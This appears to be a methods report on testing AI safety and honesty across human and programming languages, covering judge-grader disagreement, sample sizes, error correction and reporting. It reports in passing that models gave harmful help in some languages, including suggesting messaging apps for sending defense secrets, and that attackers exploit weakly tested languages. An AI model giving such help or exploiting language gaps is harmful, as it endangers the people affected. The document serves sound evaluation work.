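The model judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Answers on which the judge and people disagreed |
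|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The judge's most common mistake was accepting a harmful answer because it opened with a warning. The judge could also miss local details. When asked for defense secrets, the models refused in Farsi but suggested sending such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, and the judge did not flag the suggestion.

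Such errors can hide a gap between languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' February 2025 statement on the exercise, notes that the automatic results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them. The reviewers found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

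The amount of data in a language is a poor predictor of how well a judge will do. Judges disagreed with people most often in Japanese, which has plenty of data, and Kiswahili was among the languages with the least disagreement despite having little data. The ranking of languages also changed with the task. In a follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes gave agents 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks and another on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a team that had checked its judge only on Kiswahili chat answers would have missed the problem.

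Other studies have found that judges agree well with people in some low-resource languages and less well in others. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge's safe-or-unsafe labels agreed closely with human labels in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi (0.81 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges matched people on more than 85% of answers in most languages, but did notably worse in Igbo.

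Many researchers use model judges without checking their accuracy in the languages being judged. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human labels or other trusted answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where the check was least needed. Eight reported no check, and three of those used the judge on text in low-resource languages.

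Checking an AI judge against human graders can be less reliable when the graders depend on machine translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), two people graded 300 answers in ten languages, and the judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with them on 93% to 97% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. But native speakers read only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the graders used Google Translate for the other non-English languages. If the translation made a garbled or ambiguous Javanese answer seem clear, the graders and the judge could agree and both be wrong.

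### Safe, unsafe or unusable

In the ten-language exercise, unintelligible and invented answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in the other languages. Some Kiswahili answers repeated the prompt. The Telugu grader marked many answers harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. Models also answered in the wrong language. One model replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, and one replied to Cantonese prompts in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time.

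The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise because a garbled answer is neither safe nor unsafe. The agent exercise kept that label but still counted some lack of skill as a safety failure. On harmless tasks with a hidden risk, such as posting a file that contains a password, an agent failed if it couldn't operate its tools, which explains some of the low pass rates. This matters because agents in English failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

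A clearer scheme gives each answer to a harmful request one of three labels:

- **Safe:** the model refuses, or gives a relevant answer that doesn't help with the harm.
- **Unsafe:** the answer gives real help with the harm, even if it starts with a warning.
- **Unusable:** the answer is garbled, off the subject or cut short, so nobody could act on it.

Graders can record separately whether the answer is in the prompt's language, since a clear refusal in English may protect a Telugu speaker who reads English but confuse one who doesn't. For factual questions, the corresponding labels are correct, wrong, abstained and unusable.

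Suppose that out of 100 answers to harmful requests in Telugu, 50 are safe, 10 are unsafe and 40 are unusable. The model gives harmful help in 10% of all answers, but in 17% of the usable ones (10 of 60). The first rate measures the present danger, while the second roughly indicates what could happen if the model's Telugu improved and its refusals didn't. Unusable answers can be much rarer in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of Grok models' answers showed signs that the model hadn't understood the request.

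### Building a coverage table

A coverage table lists what a developer has tested and, just as importantly, what it hasn't. Each row is a combination of language, script and field, and each column is a behavior. The cells hold the number of test items, and later the results. This small example is invented:

| Language and script | Field | Harmful requests | Similar harmless requests | Questions with stated confidence | Names to look up |
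|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | General | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | General | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | Not tested |
| Hindi, Latin letters | General | 300 | 300 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yoruba | General | 300 | 300 | 500 | Not tested |
| Yoruba | Medicine | 300 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| English, with Racket code | Programming | 300 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| English | Law of a small jurisdiction | Not tested | Not tested | 500 | 500 |

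The names in the last column are references, court cases or software packages.

Filling in the whole table is impractical. With 20 languages, five fields and four behaviors, it has 400 cells, and 300 items per cell would make 120,000 items. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from an industry body for AI developers, suggests three tiers. A few high-priority languages would get full coverage, more languages would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. The brief is about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the tiers would work for honesty too. For jailbreaks, it recommends testing more languages than ordinary use would justify, since an attacker can pick any language.

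#### Choosing the languages

The government exercises used languages that the institutes' own staff could read, which is practical but leaves out most of the world's low-resource languages. Testers can instead start from the six resource classes of Joshi and colleagues and take at least one or two languages from each class that has enough speakers to recruit graders. Within each class, they can choose languages from different families and with different scripts. If all the low-resource languages in a test come from one family, testers can't separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of that family's grammar. They can then choose between similar candidates by number of users, which should include second-language users.

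Choosing a diverse set of languages by eye doesn't work very well. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and Schlichtkrull (2024) found that the language samples researchers had called diverse differed widely in their actual diversity. Their method selects languages systematically by structural features such as word order, and they show that the choice of languages affects how well results generalize.

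The Frontier Model Forum's criteria for choosing languages also include regional threats and the chance that attackers will exploit a language. These are good reasons to include a language, but a sample chosen for risk will overstate the average failure rate, so a report should mark the languages chosen for these reasons.

#### Combining translated and native-written items

Measuring a transfer gap requires translated items, but translation can accidentally change a request. In the ten-language exercise, an English prompt asked a model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt asked for help violating the copyright on a work by T. S. Eliot, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese grader was working. Translating each item back into English and having a second native speaker compare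 the two versions would catch many errors like the Malay one. Catching the copyright problem requires someone who knows the local law.

Native-written items can cover dangers that no English prompt mentions, as in the African benchmark that participants wrote themselves. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) does this systematically, using 25 categories of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, platforms and laws. In the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya was one of only two members outside the lead institutes to contribute new tasks.

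A team has to translate native-written items into English to compare a model's results in the two languages. If the model gives bad advice about a Nigerian pesticide in both Hausa and English, the cause is probably missing knowledge. If it fails only in Hausa, the language is the more likely cause. The team can also translate the items first written in English the other way, so that every item appears in both languages. The native-written and English-written sets should still have separate scores, because a combined average depends on how many items of each kind the team wrote.

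### How many prompts are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If a model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent prompts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 100 test prompts in a language, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 3%. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 300 prompts in that language with no failures. A test planned to allow one failure needs about 475 prompts, and one that allows two needs about 630.

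Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with 50 direct harmful requests. In English, none of the answers was unsafe, but the two-sided 95% interval for the unsafe rate still reached 7.1%. In Yoruba, one answer was unsafe, with an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%, so this comparison alone can't show a difference. Adding 25 requests with extra context and combining five languages gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, compared with none out of 75 in English. Gaikwad calculates a probability of 0.0013 that a gap like this would arise by chance. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages.

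The 3/n rule holds only if the test results are independent. Suppose a team writes 30 requests and rephrases each in ten ways, making 300 prompts. If the model always treats the ten versions alike, the prompts provide no more evidence than 30 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score is 10%, not 1%.

Running the same prompt several times shows how consistently a model responds, though it doesn't add new requests to the test. A model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and found that answers varied more in low-resource languages, so a single run can misrepresent how a model treats a particular Swahili request.

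#### The worst of many languages

When a developer tests many languages, chance alone can make the worst-scoring one look bad. Suppose that 40 languages all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each gets 100 prompts. Each language will average five failures, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Among the 40 languages, the highest count will usually be about ten and the lowest about one. The measured failure rates would then range from about 1% to 10%, even though the true rate is the same for every language.

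The best check is to retest the worst few languages with new prompts. If a language did badly only by chance, its failure rate will fall back toward 5%, but if the problem is real, the rate will stay near 10%. Chance can also make a language look better than it is. When each of 40 languages is tested with 300 prompts, zero failures in a language rules out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence, but with so many languages, a few of those conclusions could be wrong. Being 95% confident that all 40 are right takes about 670 prompts per language.

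### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the measured failure rate. The judge's detection rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

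The formula comes from medical screening, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for model judges. The flagged answers include both real failures and false alarms. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the judge flags a share $d\theta + f(1-\theta)$ of all answers. Solving for $\theta$ gives the formula.

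In this invented example, the judge flags 12% of answers in both English and Yoruba, so the uncorrected failure rates are the same. It wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers in each language, but it detects 90% of failures in English and only 60% in Yoruba. The true failure rate is therefore (0.12 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 10.3%, in English and (0.12 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or 15.8%, in Yoruba.

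The Japanese team's results allow the same calculation with real numbers, for 400 prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Detection rate | 51% | 37% |
| False alarms | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |

The judge and the graders disagreed on acceptability for 10% of the first model's answers and 5% of the second's. Every disagreement was a failure that the judge had missed, so the failure rates it reported were half the graders' figures or less. The Japanese team describes the judge as promising for screening. Its warnings are trustworthy because it raised no false alarms, but a screen that misses half of the failures can't show that a model is safe. The graders could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have pulled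 their grades toward them. The agent exercise kept the verdicts out of the graders' main worksheet for this reason.

#### Why each language needs its own check

A judge's error rates measured on one model or language may not hold for another. In the Japanese data, using the first model's detection rate for the second would give a failure rate of 5.4% instead of 7.5%, and using the second's for the first would give 28% instead of 20.3%. The second model had only 30 failures, so the two detection rates may differ by chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing error rates can even reverse a comparison between two models while making the wrong answer look certain. Fiedler's tests used exam questions and compared models, not languages. But a judge's reading ability clearly differs between English and Yoruba, so using English error rates for Yoruba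 is probably at least as risky.

The correction adds uncertainty, especially when the judge is weak. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited answers from the model under test, narrowing the 95% interval for the corrected score to below 10 points takes about 200 human labels, and each language needs its own set.

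Rare failures make this harder. If 5% of answers are unsafe, 200 random answers will contain about ten unsafe ones. If the judge catches six of those, its detection rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. In the Yoruba example, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 11% to 32%. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by labeling more failures, but they shouldn't look for them only among the answers that the judge flagged, because that would make the detection rate look perfect. If too few readers of a language are available to check the judge, it is better to have people grade a small sample directly and report a wide interval.

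### Programming languages need no model judge

For code, a tester can replace the model judge with three mechanical checks:

- **Registry:** look up every package that the program installs or declares in a dated copy of the language's registry, leaving out the standard library. As the Rust studies showed, the check has to separate real dependencies from ordinary code.
- **Compiler:** compile the program with a fixed version of the language, and record whether it fails because of invalid syntax or for another reason. An interpreter can do part of this for languages that aren't compiled.
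- **Test suite:** run the program on tests that the model hasn't seen, and count it as correct only if it passes all of them.

Mechanical checks avoid a language bias found in models that judge software. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) used six models to judge the same software projects with instructions in five human languages. GPT-4o had the highest score in English, but Gemini had the highest in Arabic and Hindi.

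A team can measure a test suite's errors much as it would measure a judge's. A correct solution written by an expert should pass in every language. If the Racket version fails, the fault is in the tests. The team can then deliberately add bugs to correct programs and count how many the tests catch. If the tests catch 95% of the bugs in Python and 70% in Racket, the Racket success rate is too high because more faulty programs pass.

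When agent tests also vary the human language, translation can break the tools, because they contain words. In the institutes' agent exercise, a translator might change a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool would fail even if the agent made no mistake.

#### Adding stated confidence

To test calibration, the tester asks the model for the probability that its program will pass every test, before it sees any results. An agent that can run code should give its estimate after its own checks and before the hidden tests, because its tools are part of what it can do. The comparison between languages then has to hold difficulty constant:

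1. Run each task about ten times in Python and ten times in Racket.
2. Use half of the runs to sort the tasks in each language into bands by success rate, for example 40% to 60%.
3. Use the other half to measure success and average confidence in each band, so that luck in the first half doesn't carry over.
4. Compare the same band in the two languages.

Here are some invented results for the middle band:

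| | Success | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Racket | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

The tasks are equally hard for the model in both languages, so the extra 15 points suggest that the model fails to adjust for the language itself. Within each band, the tester can also check whether confidence was higher for the programs that passed.

The same method works for specialist fields that have a complete catalog. A tester can look up court cases in an official database and part numbers in a manufacturer's list, then compare the model's confidence on popular and obscure subjects that are equally hard for it. Where no catalog exists, as with the default settings of much industrial equipment, an expert has to check the answers, so the sample will be smaller.

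### What to report

A model's average failure rate across languages depends on how the languages are weighted. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests in English, 4% in Hindi and 20% in Yoruba. The unweighted average is 8.7%. If 80% of requests are in English, 18% in Hindi and 2% in Yoruba, the average weighted by requests is 2.7%. Both figures are correct, but a Yoruba speaker couldn't learn about the 20% failure rate from either. A useful report therefore gives the failure rate for the worst language alongside the average, after a second test to confirm that it is the worst.

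The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, and advises against a single combined score. It also recommends reporting how often graders disagreed, and testing the model and the finished product separately, because a filter around the model can fail in a language the model handles well, or the other way around.

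For each cell of the coverage table, readers need at least:

- the number of independent items and how many the team translated or wrote in the language
- the counts of safe, unsafe and unusable answers, or of correct, wrong, abstained and unusable ones
- a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge correction
- the refusal rate on harmless requests
- who checked the judge, in which language, and on how many answers

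The report should also include the table's empty cells. Gaikwad proposes that every benchmark state which languages, legal systems and uses it leaves out, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the omissions matter. If a model has users in 100 languages but was tested in only seven, listing the other 93 would be more informative than reporting the average score to another decimal place.

### Predicting results for untested languages

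Even a good test will cover only a small share of the world's 7,000 or so languages, so developers will want to predict the rest. A precise average doesn't help much in predicting the failure rate for a single language. If a team tested 12 languages and found an average failure rate of 6%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between languages, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 4% to 8%. For one more language, it would run from zero to about 13%. That range assumes the 12 are a random sample, but tested languages usually have more data than untested ones, so the true range is probably wider.

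Past results help predict which prompts will get unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations (versions and settings of commercial models). For each answer, it combines how safe the configuration is in general, how hard the prompt is to handle safely, and how much difficulty the language adds. Its AUROC for predicting whether an answer would be safe was 94.0%, or 87.5% for a language left out of the fitting. Much of that success probably comes from data on the same configurations and prompts in other languages. So a prompt that gets unsafe answers in Thai and Korean is a good one to try in Javanese, but the failure rate there still can't be inferred from this result.

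The amount of data in a language doesn't reliably predict that rate. In the same study, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, whose answers were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Skill may be easier to predict than refusal. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) found that the data available for a language best predicted how accurately models answered questions about its structure, followed by the language's similarity to English. Similarity is a less reliable predictor when little else is known about the languages. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) uses languages' structural features to predict how well one language transfers to another. When both languages in a pair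 were new to the method, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the actual results.

A team can measure how well it predicts results for untested languages by leaving out each tested language in turn, predicting its result from the others, and recording the error. If the typical error is 2 points, the team can use the predictions to help decide which languages to test next. If it is 10 points, the team has little basis for any claim about a language it hasn't tested. Errors will probably be larger for languages unlike any in the test, and an attacker looking for a weak point can try those languages first.
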